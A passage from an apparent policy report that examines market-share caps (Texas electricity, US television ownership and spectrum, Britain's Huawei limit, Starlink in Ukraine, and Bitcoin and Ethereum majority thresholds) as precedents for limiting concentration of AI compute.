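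A company can also be pivotal because of where its plants are. Imagine a city in the same region that needs 10 GW. Transmission lines can bring in 6 GW, and plants in the city can produce 5 GW, of which one company owns 3 GW. Without that company the city has only 8 GW, so the company is pivotal there with 3 percent of the region's capacity. Texas law lets the commission order new transmission lines where bottlenecks give a company market power. The 2007 proposal to apply the cap to zones would have caught such a company only if its share of a zone was above 20 percent.

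A recent merger suggests that the federal authorities also regard 20 percent as too generous. When the generator Constellation bought its competitor Calpine, the Texas commission required no sales, because the companies would together control about 12.8 percent of ERCOT's capacity, according to Steptoe. The Justice Department (2025) alleged that the merger would reduce competition and required them to sell two Texas plants, the Jack A. Fusco plant near Houston and the Gregory plant near Corpus Christi. Because the case was settled, it does not prove that the merger would have raised prices.

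### What the pivotal-supplier test adds to a cap

To prevent any company from being pivotal at the busiest time, a cap must be no higher than the share of capacity that is spare then. A 15 percent cap is enough if 15 percent is spare, but if only 5 percent is spare, the cap has to be 5 percent, which means at least twenty companies. That may be impractical in a small country, where some companies would be too small to build a large power station.

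More capacity can solve the same problem without a lower cap. If the region in the example builds another 15 GW and the largest company grows to 23 GW, the company's share is still 20 percent, but its competitors now have 92 GW, enough to meet demand of 85 GW without it. Somebody has to pay for plants that stand idle most of the time, but those plants also help when a storm or breakdown shuts down others.

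The test would work badly as a legal limit on ownership. A company could comply in the morning and break the limit that afternoon because hot weather raised demand or a competitor's plant failed. Investors could not plan around such a limit, and a company could not sell a power station for a few hours to comply with it. The test is more useful for deciding when a regulator should closely watch or restrict a company's prices, while a fixed percentage limits what the company may buy or build.

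Texas already combines a cap with rules on conduct in the same law. Withholding production counts as an abuse, and the commission can fine a company for it or make it give up the excess revenue. A high market share in a competitive market is not an abuse by itself. The cap reduces the number of hours in which one company can dictate the price, and the conduct rules apply in the remaining hours. Those rules work only if the monitor can tell deliberate withholding from a real breakdown, which is one reason it needs access to the control centre.

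For compute, a regulator would need to know how much of the world's capacity was idle and how quickly a customer could move to it. If nearly every chip was busy, an owner with 5 percent could be pivotal while complying with any of the caps proposed so far. But a developer can often postpone training a model for a week, whereas a hospital relying on an AI system may not be able to wait an hour. An owner's power would depend on which customers it served as well as how many chips it had.

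## Limits on television stations and radio spectrum in the United States

From 2004 the United States barred any owner from holding television stations that together reached more than 39 percent of households. In August 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and mobile operators, voted to repeal the limit, five months after waiving it for a company whose stations would reach 80 percent. The FCC had already ended a cap on how much radio spectrum each mobile operator could hold in 2003. Both times it replaced a fixed limit with a review of each deal.

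### What the 39 percent limit counted

Under the rule, the FCC could not grant or transfer a station licence to an owner whose stations would then reach more than 39 percent of American television households. To calculate reach, the FCC added up the households in every local market where the owner had a station and divided by the national total. It used the ratings company Nielsen's division of the country into 210 markets, and counted each market once, however many stations the owner had there.

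Reach counts all the households a company's stations can serve, though many may not be watching. Two companies with stations in the same city both reach all its households, so every company in the industry could have a reach of 100 percent at once, which is impossible with shares of Texas's generating capacity. A company could also buy a second station in a city without increasing its reach, so a separate rule limited how many it could own in one market, normally to two.

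The national limit was originally a limit on the number of stations. The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission’s Rules* (2026), the draft repeal order, gives its history.

| Year | Most that one owner could have | Who chose the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations | FCC |
| 1944 | 5 stations | FCC |
| 1954 | 7 stations | FCC |
| 1984 | 12 stations | FCC |
| 1985 | 12 stations reaching 25 percent of households | FCC |
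| 1996 | 35 percent of households, any number of stations | Congress |
| 2003 | 45 percent | FCC |
| 2004 | 39 percent | Congress |

In 1984 the FCC planned to drop the limit on the number of stations after six years, because it thought it could do so without harming competition or the range of viewpoints on air. In 1985 it cancelled that plan and added the limit on reach, because an owner could otherwise have put all 12 stations in the largest cities.

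By 2003 the FCC's only remaining reason for a cap was to protect local programming. National networks such as ABC and NBC own stations in some cities. Elsewhere they rely on affiliates, which are stations that belong to other companies but carry the network's programmes. An affiliate may refuse a network programme and show something local instead, and it has bargaining power over such choices because the network needs it to reach viewers. A network that owned stations everywhere would need no affiliates. The cap therefore protected the affiliates' bargaining power against the networks, as well as limiting the size of any one owner.

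### Counting half the households

Television stations broadcast in two frequency bands, VHF and the higher UHF. Analogue UHF signals reached fewer viewers, so in 1985 the FCC decided to count only half the households in a UHF station's market.

Suppose a company has VHF stations in markets with 10 percent of the country's households and UHF stations in other markets with 58 percent. It reaches 68 percent of households, but the FCC counts all of the VHF households and only half of the UHF households. The total is 39 percent, so the company complies with the limit. A company with only UHF stations could reach 78 percent of households and also comply.

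Full-power stations finished switching to digital broadcasting in June 2009, which removed the reason for the discount, because the FCC considers UHF at least as good as VHF for digital signals. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016, but owners and affiliates of UHF stations objected, and it restored the discount in April 2017. It argued that the discount and the cap worked together, so it should not remove one without reviewing the other. Opponents sued, but in 2018 a court dismissed the case because they lacked standing, the legal right to bring it. The FCC's promised review did not produce a decision until 2026.

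A compute cap could end up with a similar discount. Regulators might count older chips at half their speed because those chips were poor at training large models. If new software later fixed that problem, companies that had bought the chips would have good reason to defend the discount.

### Running a station that another company owns

The FCC's attribution rule covered owners, partners, directors and many stockholders. But a company can run a station without owning any of it, while another firm, which critics call a sidecar, holds the licence. The company can sell the station's advertising time under a joint sales agreement, and can supply staff, equipment and news programmes under a shared services agreement.

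Suppose a company already at the 39 percent limit wants a VHF station in a city with 6 percent of the country's households. A friendly firm buys the station and hires the company to sell its advertising, produce its news and negotiate the fees that cable companies pay to carry it. The company now runs stations that reach 45 percent of households by the FCC's method, but its official figure stays at 39 percent if the FCC ignores the contracts.

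In 2017, the FCC dropped a rule that counted some joint sales agreements as ownership, but it had to bring the rule back after losing in an appeals court, according to Radio Online's *FCC Order Reinstates 2016 Quadrennial Media Ownership Rules*. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2021, and the FCC dropped the rule again.

Nexstar, the country's largest owner of television stations, had to give up the New York station WPIX to comply with the cap when it bought its competitor Tribune Media in 2019. Mission Broadcasting later held the licence, but in 2024 the FCC preliminarily found that Nexstar had apparently taken control of the station. Cable industry groups alleged that Nexstar had complete authority to negotiate the station's fees. The case was still open in March 2026, according to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026). That decision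 waived the cap for Nexstar, which made the groups' objection irrelevant.

A cloud company that has reached a compute cap could fund a friendly firm's chip purchases, and could also run that firm's data centre and choose its customers.

### The Nexstar-Tegna merger

In August 2025 Nexstar agreed to buy Tegna, which owned 64 full-power stations, for $6.2 billion. The combined company would have 265 stations, or 259 after station sales that Nexstar promised, though its size varies greatly depending on the measure used.

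| Measure | Nexstar with Tegna |
|---|---|
| Share of the country's 1,777 full-power stations | just under 15 percent |
| Reach with the UHF discount | 54.5 percent |
| Reach without the discount | about 80 percent |

The difference between the last two figures implies that about 51 percent of households were in markets that the FCC counted at half. Even with the discount, Nexstar was far over the limit and needed a waiver. It also wanted to own more than two stations in each of 23 local markets.

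The head of the FCC's Media Bureau approved the merger on 19 March 2026 without a vote of the commissioners. The bureau argued that streaming had changed the balance the cap was supposed to protect, because networks depend less on affiliates now that their parent companies can reach viewers directly. Peacock, the streaming service of NBC's parent, had 28.4 million American subscribers by late 2023. The bureau reasoned that a larger Nexstar would help local stations stand up to the networks. Nexstar also promised more local news and offered to extend its contracts with cable and satellite companies at existing rates for a time.

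This is a serious argument about networks, but it doesn't address Nexstar's power over everyone else. Satellite and cable companies said that Nexstar would use its size to demand higher fees, which their customers would end up paying. The promise on rates would only postpone that problem. Newsmax, a conservative news channel, doubted that Nexstar could achieve the $300 million a year in gains it expected without laying off journalists.

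On the day of the approval, eight state attorneys general and the satellite broadcaster DirecTV sued, and Nexstar completed the purchase, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. approves $6.2 billion merger set to reshape local TV*. On 17 April a federal judge in California, Troy Nunley, ordered Nexstar not to combine the businesses or influence Tegna's management until a trial. Nunley found the merger "presumed likely to violate antitrust laws", Stelter (2026) reported in *Federal judge blocks politically fraught TV station merger*. This antitrust question is separate from whether the FCC could waive its cap.

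Keeping the companies apart proved difficult. Nunley later had to clarify that Nexstar executives could not sit on Tegna's board, and he admonished the companies for not disclosing that three Nexstar officials had joined it, according to Law360's *Nexstar Execs Can't Be On Tegna Board, Judge Clarifies*.

The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed challenges to the FCC's own decision on 9 July (Jacobson, 2026, *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal*). Nexstar meanwhile appealed against Nunley's order. A three-judge panel heard that appeal on 17 November, by which time 13 states were involved (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). Nexstar wanted to keep Tegna's stations separate in only 31 markets and integrate the rest, and the judges asked how that could work (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Probes Nexstar Plan To Carve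 Out Tegna Stations*). The trial is set for 9 July 2027 (TV Tech, *Court Denies Stay of Nexstar-Tegna Merger*), almost two years after the companies announced the deal.

### The repeal and the argument over who could make it

The FCC repealed the national cap on 6 August 2026 by two votes to one, with the two Republicans in favour and the only Democrat against (FCC, 2026). It published the full order on 1 October (Jacobson, 2026, *FCC Formally Erases Congressionally-Mandated National TV Reach Cap*). Unless a court or Congress restores the cap, the United States will have no national limit on television ownership for the first time since 1941. The campaign group Free Press has promised to sue.

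The legal dispute is about how Congress set the cap. In 1996 and again in 2004, Congress told the FCC to "modify its rules" to set a particular percentage. The FCC argues that a rule it made on Congress's instruction is still its own rule, so it may change it later. It relies on a 2002 decision in which the appeals court in Washington said Congress could have written the 35 percent cap into the statute if it wanted to stop the FCC from changing it.

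Opponents point out that in 2004 Congress reversed the FCC's increase to 45 percent, which suggests that it did not mean to let the FCC raise the cap again. The 2004 law also exempted the cap from the FCC's regular reviews of its ownership rules. Commissioner Anna M. Gomez, who dissented, wrote of the cap that "only Congress can change it" (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2026). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, also doubted that the FCC could act alone, according to CNN's *FCC repeals national TV ownership cap, a win for Trump-aligned broadcasters* (2026).

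Texas lawmakers avoided this problem by writing their limit on power companies into statute, so the regulator could not raise it on its own. Anyone drafting a compute cap could do the same, which would make the cap harder to remove but also harder to correct if compute grows unexpectedly.

The FCC also cited the cap's weakness as a reason to abolish it. The agency noted in its draft order that the UHF discount already let an owner reach 78 percent of households, so repeal would not be a radical departure. A generous counting method that has been in place for decades can make the official limit look like a formality.

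### The cap on radio spectrum

Mobile operators need radio spectrum to carry calls and data, and an operator that held most of the spectrum in a city could keep competitors out. In 1994 the FCC limited each operator to 45 megahertz (MHz) in any one area. The cap applied to about 180 MHz, so no operator could hold more than about a quarter of it, and it took at least four operators to use it all. This was an absolute cap, but it worked like a share cap because the total amount of spectrum it covered hardly changed.

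Operators argued that the cap stopped them from adding capacity in large cities, where traffic was growing fastest. Supporters answered that it left room for smaller companies and spared the FCC a long argument over every deal. In 2001 the FCC decided that there was enough competition to judge deals individually. It raised the limit to 55 MHz everywhere, then ended the cap at the start of 2003.

Since then the FCC has used a screen, typically set at about a third of the spectrum suitable for mobile service in an area. The FCC looks more closely at a deal that would take an operator above the screen, but may still approve it. Suppose an area has 600 MHz of suitable spectrum, so the screen is 200 MHz. An operator with 150 MHz can buy another 40 MHz without crossing it. If it wants to buy 80 MHz, the FCC asks whether competitors would still have enough spectrum to win customers if the operator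 raised its prices.

The spectrum screen rises as more spectrum becomes available. The 45 MHz cap, had it been kept, would have become steadily stricter, falling from a quarter of the original total to 7.5 percent of 600 MHz. Compute quotas modelled on spectrum caps would have this problem sooner.

Six companies sold mobile service nationwide in 2003. The mergers of Cingular with AT&T Wireless, Sprint with Nextel, and T-Mobile with Sprint reduced them to three. The FCC reviewed each merger separately, approving them in 2004, 2005 and 2019, and its Nexstar decision cites all three as precedents. If a cap had still applied, the FCC might have raised it to permit the mergers, but it would have had to do so openly and for every operator.

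The effect on prices is harder to judge. A gigabyte of mobile data costs far less than it did in 2003, but better technology would have made it cheaper under almost any rule, so the drop doesn't show that the mergers were harmless. Losing three competitors didn't necessarily raise prices either, since a merged operator can sometimes build a better network at lower cost. A useful test would compare prices with those in similar countries that kept four or more operators, allowing for differences in coverage and data use.

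### A fixed limit or a decision on each deal

When the FCC reviews a merger, it checks whether the deal breaks a law or rule, whether it would harm the public, and whether conditions or promises could prevent that harm. The companies must then prove that the deal has benefits. If the FCC can't conclude that the deal serves the public interest, it must send the application to a hearing. The FCC already reviewed deals below 39 percent this way, so the repeal removed the ceiling and left the FCC to judge each deal.

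Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, called the cap a "blunt instrument", according to TV Tech's *FCC Votes to Modify TV Station Ownership Caps*, and said that a deal above 39 percent might be good or bad. He is right that reach alone is a poor measure of a company's power. But under his approach a company can't know in advance what it may buy, as it can under a fixed limit. Vistra's executives knew the Texas limit and planned their merger around it. A screen is partly predictable, because a company below it can expect an easier review.

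Even a fixed limit is predictable only if companies believe the government will keep it. Nexstar announced a deal that clearly exceeded the cap. According to The Spokesman-Review, former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler thought the company assumed the Trump administration would change the rules. If officials may waive a cap whenever they see good cause, they already have to make a decision on each deal.

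A fixed limit should also be faster to apply, since checking a percentage takes less time than forecasting a merger's effects. Full reviews vary widely in length. KIOS's *2 local TV giants merged. Then a court stepped in* (2026) reports that the FCC took 15 months to block the broadcaster Sinclair's purchase of Tribune and 10 months to approve Nexstar's. The Tegna deal took seven months from announcement to approval, even though it needed a waiver of the national cap, but the lawsuits that followed cancelled out any time the companies had saved.

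The greatest difference between a fixed limit and case-by-case decisions may be in lobbying. Companies still lobby over a fixed limit, and CNN notes that station owners lobbied hard before Congress raised the limit in 1996. But a change to a fixed limit applies to every company and usually happens in public. When officials decide each deal, every company has a reason to seek its own favour, and officials can ask for something in return.

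KIOS describes how this could work. In September 2025 Carr suggested that ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel should lose his job over on-air remarks. Nexstar, whose merger needed FCC approval, then pulled Kimmel's programme from its ABC stations, though he later returned. President Trump had been ambivalent about the merger, but in February 2026 he endorsed it as a way to weaken the national networks. Carr publicly agreed four hours later, and the FCC approved the deal the next month. None of this proves that Nexstar traded programming for approval, and Carr had other reasons for relaxing the limit. But even without an explicit bargain, a company in Nexstar's position could see what might please the regulator.

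Critics expect the repeal to make this problem worse. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC votes in favor of lifting limits on TV station ownership* (2026) reports concern that Carr will reward owners friendly to Trump and punish the networks that Trump attacks. In April the FCC had called for an early review of the licences of Disney's eight stations, a day after Trump demanded that ABC, which Disney owns, fire Kimmel.

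Case-by-case approval could give officials even more influence over AI companies, because a company that needs more chips every few months would have to keep asking for permission. A government could approve purchases by developers that gave it special access to their models and delay purchases by those that refused. A fixed cap with no waivers would give officials fewer chances to make such demands, but it would sometimes block harmless or useful deals. The Nexstar case suggests keeping a second enforcer under either method, because state governments and a private company used a different law to stop the merger after federal officials had approved it.

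## Dependence on one supplier: Huawei in Britain and Starlink in Ukraine

In January 2020 the British government allowed telecoms operators to use equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in up to 35 percent of the outer parts of their newest networks. Unlike the limits on power stations and broadcasters, this cap restricted how much each operator could depend on a supplier and left the supplier free to grow. Within six months the government replaced it with a plan to remove Huawei equipment from 5G mobile networks altogether. Ukraine had no such limit in 2022, when its army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX.

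### Why Britain allowed Huawei a limited share

A mobile network has a core, which identifies users and routes calls, and an access network, which includes the masts that connect phones to it. The UK government's *New plans to safeguard country’s telecoms network* said operators should keep high-risk suppliers out of the core of 5G and gigabit broadband networks and apply the 35 percent cap elsewhere.

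The reasoning came from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. NCSC (2020) considered Huawei high risk because Chinese law could compel it to harm Britain, its engineering was poor, and it already had a large share of the British market. But the NCSC also saw a danger in having too few suppliers, and it presented "a hard cap of 35%" as a balance between the two risks. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness who had chaired a board monitoring Huawei's equipment told MPs that the number of companies supplying radio access equipment had fallen from around a dozen to three in a decade. Without Huawei, only Nokia and Ericsson would be left, which the witness called "quite a shaky basis" for security.

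The agency's advice includes no calculation for the 35 percent figure. The figure is slightly more than an equal share among three suppliers, and it matches the government's estimate of Huawei's share of mobile access networks in July 2019.

Operators had to apply the cap to each network separately, using different measures for different equipment:

- For 5G masts, Huawei could serve at most 35 percent of sites and carry at most 35 percent of expected traffic.
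- For full-fibre broadband, it could serve at most 35 percent of the premises that the network passed.
- For other equipment outside the core, it could supply at most 35 percent of each type.

The two tests for masts stopped operators from getting around the cap by putting Huawei equipment at their busiest sites. Suppose an operator has 10,000 sites and uses Huawei at 3,000 of them, or 30 percent. If those sites are in city centres and carry half the traffic, the operator passes the test on sites but fails the test on traffic. Neither test applied region by region, however, so an operator could still have used Huawei for every mast in one region.

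Britain could enforce this kind of cap without authority over Huawei because it applied to British operators. A government that can't regulate a foreign chipmaker or cloud company could likewise limit how much its own companies buy from that supplier.

### What the cap cost

DCMS's *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020* (2020), the responsible ministry's cost assessment, estimated that excluding high-risk suppliers from the core and capping them elsewhere would cost about £1.58 billion over ten years. The cap accounted for nearly £1.5 billion of that, and the exclusion from the core for £72 million. Excluding these suppliers entirely from 5G and full-fibre networks would cost about £2.10 billion, so the cap would save only about a quarter.

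The cap was expensive partly because early 5G equipment had to work with the 4G equipment already on the mast. An operator that changed its 5G supplier often had to replace its 4G equipment too. Vodafone's network chief, Andrea Donà, said this had forced the company to scale back 5G, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*.

### Why the cap lasted less than six months

The United States had restricted sales of American technology to Huawei in May 2019. In most cases, the restrictions applied only to products with more than 25 percent American content, and Huawei concluded that many of its products fell below that threshold. It also stockpiled parts and designed its own replacements. The British agency took these sanctions into account when it recommended the cap.

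In May 2020 the United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei. Manufacturers anywhere in the world now needed an American licence to make chips to Huawei's designs if they used controlled American technology, however little of it the product contained. In a summary of its analysis, the NCSC said this changed the risk in Britain because it left Huawei with two options. The company could redesign its products around other companies' chips, but this would probably introduce faults, and the United States could easily block it too. Or it could build a supply chain without American technology, which the agency thought would normally take decades.

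The sanctions also threatened the inspections on which the cap depended. Operators could use a high-risk supplier only if the agency had a plan to manage the danger. The plan for Huawei relied on a centre in Banbury that examined the company's products under the agency's direction. The centre belonged to Huawei, so the sanctions could stop it from receiving the equipment and designs it was meant to check. Even if the agency solved that problem, it might not be able to assess equipment made with unfamiliar tools. With weaker inspections, the same 35 percent share would have been more dangerous than in January.

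On 14 July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered all Huawei equipment to be removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). It accepted that this would delay 5G by up to three years and raise costs by up to £2 billion (Advanced Television, *Huawei 5G tech must be stripped from UK by 2027*, 2020).

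The agency had not recommended quickly removing all the Huawei equipment already installed, because it thought replacing so much of the country's networks at once would be more dangerous than keeping it. It also treated fibre differently from mobile. Operators without Huawei could choose between Ericsson and Nokia for their masts, but for fibre access they had only Nokia until a newcomer, Adtran, could expand. The agency judged that depending on one supplier would be worse than continuing to use Huawei for a short time.

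### How far the removal has gone

The January 2020 advice was not binding. The government made the limits compulsory in October 2022, when it sent legal notices to 35 operators, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The text of those notices, *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*, kept the 35 percent cap for full fibre and, in 5G, as a step towards removing Huawei.

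| Deadline | Limit on Huawei |
|---|---|
| 31 July 2023 | At most 35 percent of each 5G access network |
| 31 October 2023 | At most 35 percent of each full-fibre or other gigabit access network |
| 31 December 2023 | No equipment in core functions |
| 31 December 2027 | No equipment in 5G networks |

BT's mobile network, EE, met the first deadline, according to ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024). BT missed the deadline to remove Huawei equipment from its core network, although the government had already extended it by eleven months. BT said it had removed 99 percent of the equipment and that the rest managed customers' data bundles and carried no traffic, according to Data Center Dynamics' *BT edges closer to Huawei removal from core network*.

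By March 2026, BT's technology chief, Greg McCall, was saying that Huawei was completely out of its 5G radio network and mostly out of 4G, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). The industry as a whole was still replacing Huawei equipment, and *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) cited a connectivity specialist who linked London's relatively poor 5G to that work.

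These accounts rely heavily on the companies' own statements. The communications regulator, Ofcom, collects progress reports for the government, but it had no list of breaches to publish when someone requested one. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) says the technology department would hold that information and that national security exemptions might apply to future requests. So outsiders can't easily check whether operators complied with the cap.

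Removing Huawei also created the problem that the original cap had tried to avoid. In a 2020 strategy for finding new suppliers, the UK government called reliance on Nokia and Ericsson alone "an intolerable resilience risk". Six years later, operators still had little incentive to choose anyone else. VodafoneThree chose Ericsson to supply radio equipment for 10,000 of the 17,000 sites in its new network, and Samsung got none of the British work, according to TelecomTV's *Samsung squeezed out of VodafoneThree’s £2bn UK network refresh*. Ericsson's 59 percent share of those sites is far above the 35 percent cap that once applied to Huawei. Britain couldn't apply that cap to every supplier, because two suppliers could then provide at most 70 percent between them.

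The European Union now has to decide how quickly to make a similar change. The European Commission proposed giving mobile operators 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers, but member governments dropped the deadline in September 2026, according to Reuters' *European telcos may get more time to phase out high-risk suppliers*. The governments want the timing to depend partly on whether suitable alternatives are available.

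Operators put the cost of replacing Chinese equipment at up to €40 billion. Telepolis.pl's *Miliardy na wymianę chińskiego sprzętu. Operatorzy i analitycy spierają się o koszty* reports that the consultancy Strand Consult considers this figure inflated, because it assumes a sudden replacement, while operators can change suppliers during normal upgrades. Strand also says that removing Huawei equipment in Britain cost much less than operators had predicted. Both sides may be partly right, since replacing equipment in one year can cost far more than doing it over seven.

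### Starlink in Ukraine

On the day Russia invaded in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled many modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used, run by the American company Viasat. Two days later Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk for help. SpaceX switched on Starlink within hours, and the first terminals arrived within days. Starlink at first reduced Ukraine's dependence on another supplier, but soldiers soon relied on it to direct artillery, fly drones and talk to their commanders.

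SpaceX openly limited some of these uses. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones with Starlink. Musk confirmed that he had refused an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in occupied Crimea, because he thought agreeing would make SpaceX complicit in a major escalation of the war.

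People still disagree about whether Musk cut off a service that was already working. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography, *Elon Musk*, that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack with sea drones. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. Isaacson then corrected the account, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed they had coverage and that Musk had refused to provide it.

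A more serious allegation is that Musk ordered Starlink shut down in areas including part of the Kherson region during Ukraine's southern counteroffensive in late September 2022. Reuters reported this in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order. A Ukrainian military official told the agency that troops lost contact and failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, Musk interrupted a military operation in progress. The Crimean case is less dramatic but better documented, and it is enough to show that a private owner could decide where an army could operate.

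SpaceX also had influence through its funding of the service. In September 2022 it told the Pentagon that it could not keep funding Starlink in Ukraine indefinitely, according to a letter that CNN obtained. Musk said the next month that SpaceX would continue the funding anyway. By June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract to pay for the service.

SpaceX had around two thirds of the world's working satellites in early 2026, according to counts by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell. This share is only a rough guide to its power, because Starlink's satellites fly low and each covers a small area. Starlink needs thousands of them, while a few much higher satellites can cover most of the world with a slower connection. Ukraine depended on Starlink because no other service offered small, cheap and fast terminals in such large numbers.

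SpaceX also bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. At the end of 2025, xAI had too little of the world's compute for even a 5 percent cap to affect it. Separate limits on each resource would not address the combination of an AI developer with a communications network that armies need. Structural separation could prevent that combination by barring the owner of such a network from developing advanced AI.

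### What a dependent buyer can do

A share cap protects a buyer only if other suppliers can replace the lost service before the buyer suffers serious harm. Suppose one supplier provides a share s of what the buyer needs, and the others have spare capacity r and can add g each month. If the supplier stops, the buyer is short by s − r at first and recovers after (s − r)/g months. With 10 percent spare capacity and 2.5 percent added each month, recovery takes ten months if the supplier provided 35 percent of what the buyer needs, and two years if it provided 70 percent.

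A buyer that can manage for T months should therefore keep s at or below r + gT. For an army that can't lose communications for even an hour, T is almost zero, so s must be no larger than r, the same condition as the pivotal-supplier test in electricity markets.

By this standard, a cap on Starlink would have done Ukraine far more harm than good. In April 2025 Ukraine had about 50,000 Starlink terminals and fewer than 1,000 from Eutelsat, a European competitor. If those were the only two services and Eutelsat had exactly 1,000 terminals, a 35 percent cap would have allowed about 540 Starlink terminals. To guard against a possible loss of service, the cap would have cut off nearly all of the army's satellite connections.

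A buyer needs a second supplier before it can reduce its dependence on the first, and usually has to pay for the second while the first is still working well. Germany funded Eutelsat's service in Ukraine, and the company hoped to supply 5,000 to 10,000 terminals, which would have covered headquarters and other vital users but not the whole front. A small reserve can be worth much more than its share suggests if the buyer decides in advance who gets it. The same applies to a government that buys AI from several suppliers, but a second supplier adds little protection if both rely on the same chips or answer to the same foreign government.

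Public ownership removes the private owner's veto, but it is slow to set up and moves the power to officials. The European Union's planned satellite constellation, IRIS², a partnership with private companies, was due to offer full service only around 2030. A government that owns its network can cut off its opponents, and an ally that borrows the network still depends on that government's decisions.

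Contract terms are the quickest remedy. A contract can fix the area of coverage, require months of notice before the service ends, and bar the supplier from restricting lawful military use. While SpaceX was partly donating its service, it had far more freedom than such terms would allow. But a court might not award damages until long after a battle is lost, and no contract can prevent a technical failure. Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, including along the Ukrainian front.

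A contract also offers little protection against government action. Huawei could not lawfully have kept a promise to deliver chips that American sanctions stopped it from getting. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's access to Starlink during talks over minerals. Musk denied the report.

A buyer has more time to respond to losing a supplier if the equipment keeps working without that supplier. Huawei's masts kept working after Britain stopped buying new ones, and the company offered to set aside enough equipment and spares for two operators' expected needs over five years. The British agency also recommended training people in Britain to maintain what was already installed. A satellite dish, however, becomes useless as soon as the owner turns off the service. AI developers that rent their chips are likewise more exposed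 to a sudden cut-off than those that own them, whose position is more like the British operators'.

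## Limits on one operator's share of Bitcoin mining and Ethereum staking

The percentages at which one operator endangers a blockchain follow from arithmetic, whereas lawmakers and regulators chose most of the percentages in earlier caps as reasonable compromises. A blockchain is a record of payments that many computers keep together without a central authority. Its software gives participants influence in proportion to their computing power in Bitcoin and their deposited coins in Ethereum, so anyone with a large enough share can overrule everyone else. Two large operators have faced demands to limit their own share. The Bitcoin mining pool GHash.io promised to do so in 2014, and the token holders who govern Lido, an Ethereum staking service, refused in 2022.

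### Why half of Bitcoin's computing power is enough

Bitcoin miners run machines that compete to add the next block of payments to a shared record, and one of them succeeds about every ten minutes. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the total computing power. If two versions of the record conflict, the software follows the one that took more computation to build. To undo a payment, an attacker therefore has to build a version without it and overtake the original in total computation.

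Suppose the attacker has a share q of the computing power, everyone else has p = 1 − q, and the attacker is one block behind. Let a be the chance of ever catching up. With probability q, the attacker finds the next block and draws level. Otherwise the attacker falls two blocks behind and has to gain one block twice, which has a chance of a². So a = q + pa², which has solutions q/p and 1. If q is less than half, a = q/p, and the chance of catching up from z blocks behind is (q/p)ᶻ, which shrinks quickly as z grows. If q is half or more, the attacker is certain to catch up eventually from any number of blocks behind.

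Network delays lower the threshold slightly, because honest miners waste work on outdated blocks. *Proof of Stake FAQs*, an archived guide from Ethereum's developers, puts it at about 49.5 percent for Bitcoin. A miner above the threshold can reverse its own payments, keep other people's payments out of the record and take all the mining rewards by ignoring rivals' blocks. It can't spend anyone else's coins, because that requires the owner's secret key.

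### GHash.io's promise to stay below 40 percent

A mining pool combines many owners' machines and divides the rewards, so each owner earns small, regular sums instead of waiting for a rare large one. The pool's operator usually decides which payments go into a block, so GHash.io could direct far more computing power than it owned.

The mining pool GHash.io approached 51 percent of Bitcoin mining early in 2014. It said it would never attack Bitcoin and vowed to stay below 40 percent, but broke that vow in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014). The pool passed 51 percent, according to *Bitcoin pool GHash.io commits to 40% hashrate limit after its 51% breach*, a report reposted by l33tdawg (2014). Some people tried to shrink the pool by flooding its website with traffic so that miners could not use it, SiliconANGLE (2014) reported.

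In July, at a meeting of the mining industry, GHash.io agreed to do all it could to keep its share to 39.99 percent. If it came close, it would ask miners to move their machines to other pools (CoinDesk's *GHash Commits to 40% Hashrate Cap at Bitcoin Mining Summit*). It also invited other pools to make the same promise. The pool's share was then 33 percent, according to Finance Magnates' *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit*, so the promise did not require it to shrink. Nobody had the power to punish it for breaking the promise again, and two pools that each kept to 39.99 percent could still have held a majority together.

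The limit was also too high to prevent fraud by one pool. Sellers commonly wait for six blocks, about an hour, before treating a payment as settled. An attacker with 40 percent of the computing power can secretly mine its own blocks during that hour. It will find four on average while everyone else finds six, so it is usually only about two behind when the seller hands over the goods. *Mining Hashrate Caps*, a message from Friedenbach (2014) to other Bitcoin developers, put the attacker's chance of reversing the payment at 50 percent. Waiting for ten blocks only lowers the chance to 36 percent.

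By the same formula, an attacker with 30 percent of the computing power has a 13 percent chance of success, one with 20 percent has a 1.4 percent chance, and one with 10 percent has about a 0.02 percent chance. Success becomes certain at 50 percent, but the risk is serious well below that. The formula gives the risk at each share, but people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### One third, one half and two thirds of Ethereum's stake

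Ethereum replaced mining with staking in September 2022. Participants now deposit at least 32 ether (Ethereum's currency) to run a validator, a program that proposes blocks and votes on them. If versions of the record conflict, validators follow the one with the most votes. Once validators with two thirds of the total stake have voted for a block, it becomes final and the software will not undo it. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on Ethereum's website, explains what an attacker could do with different shares of the stake.

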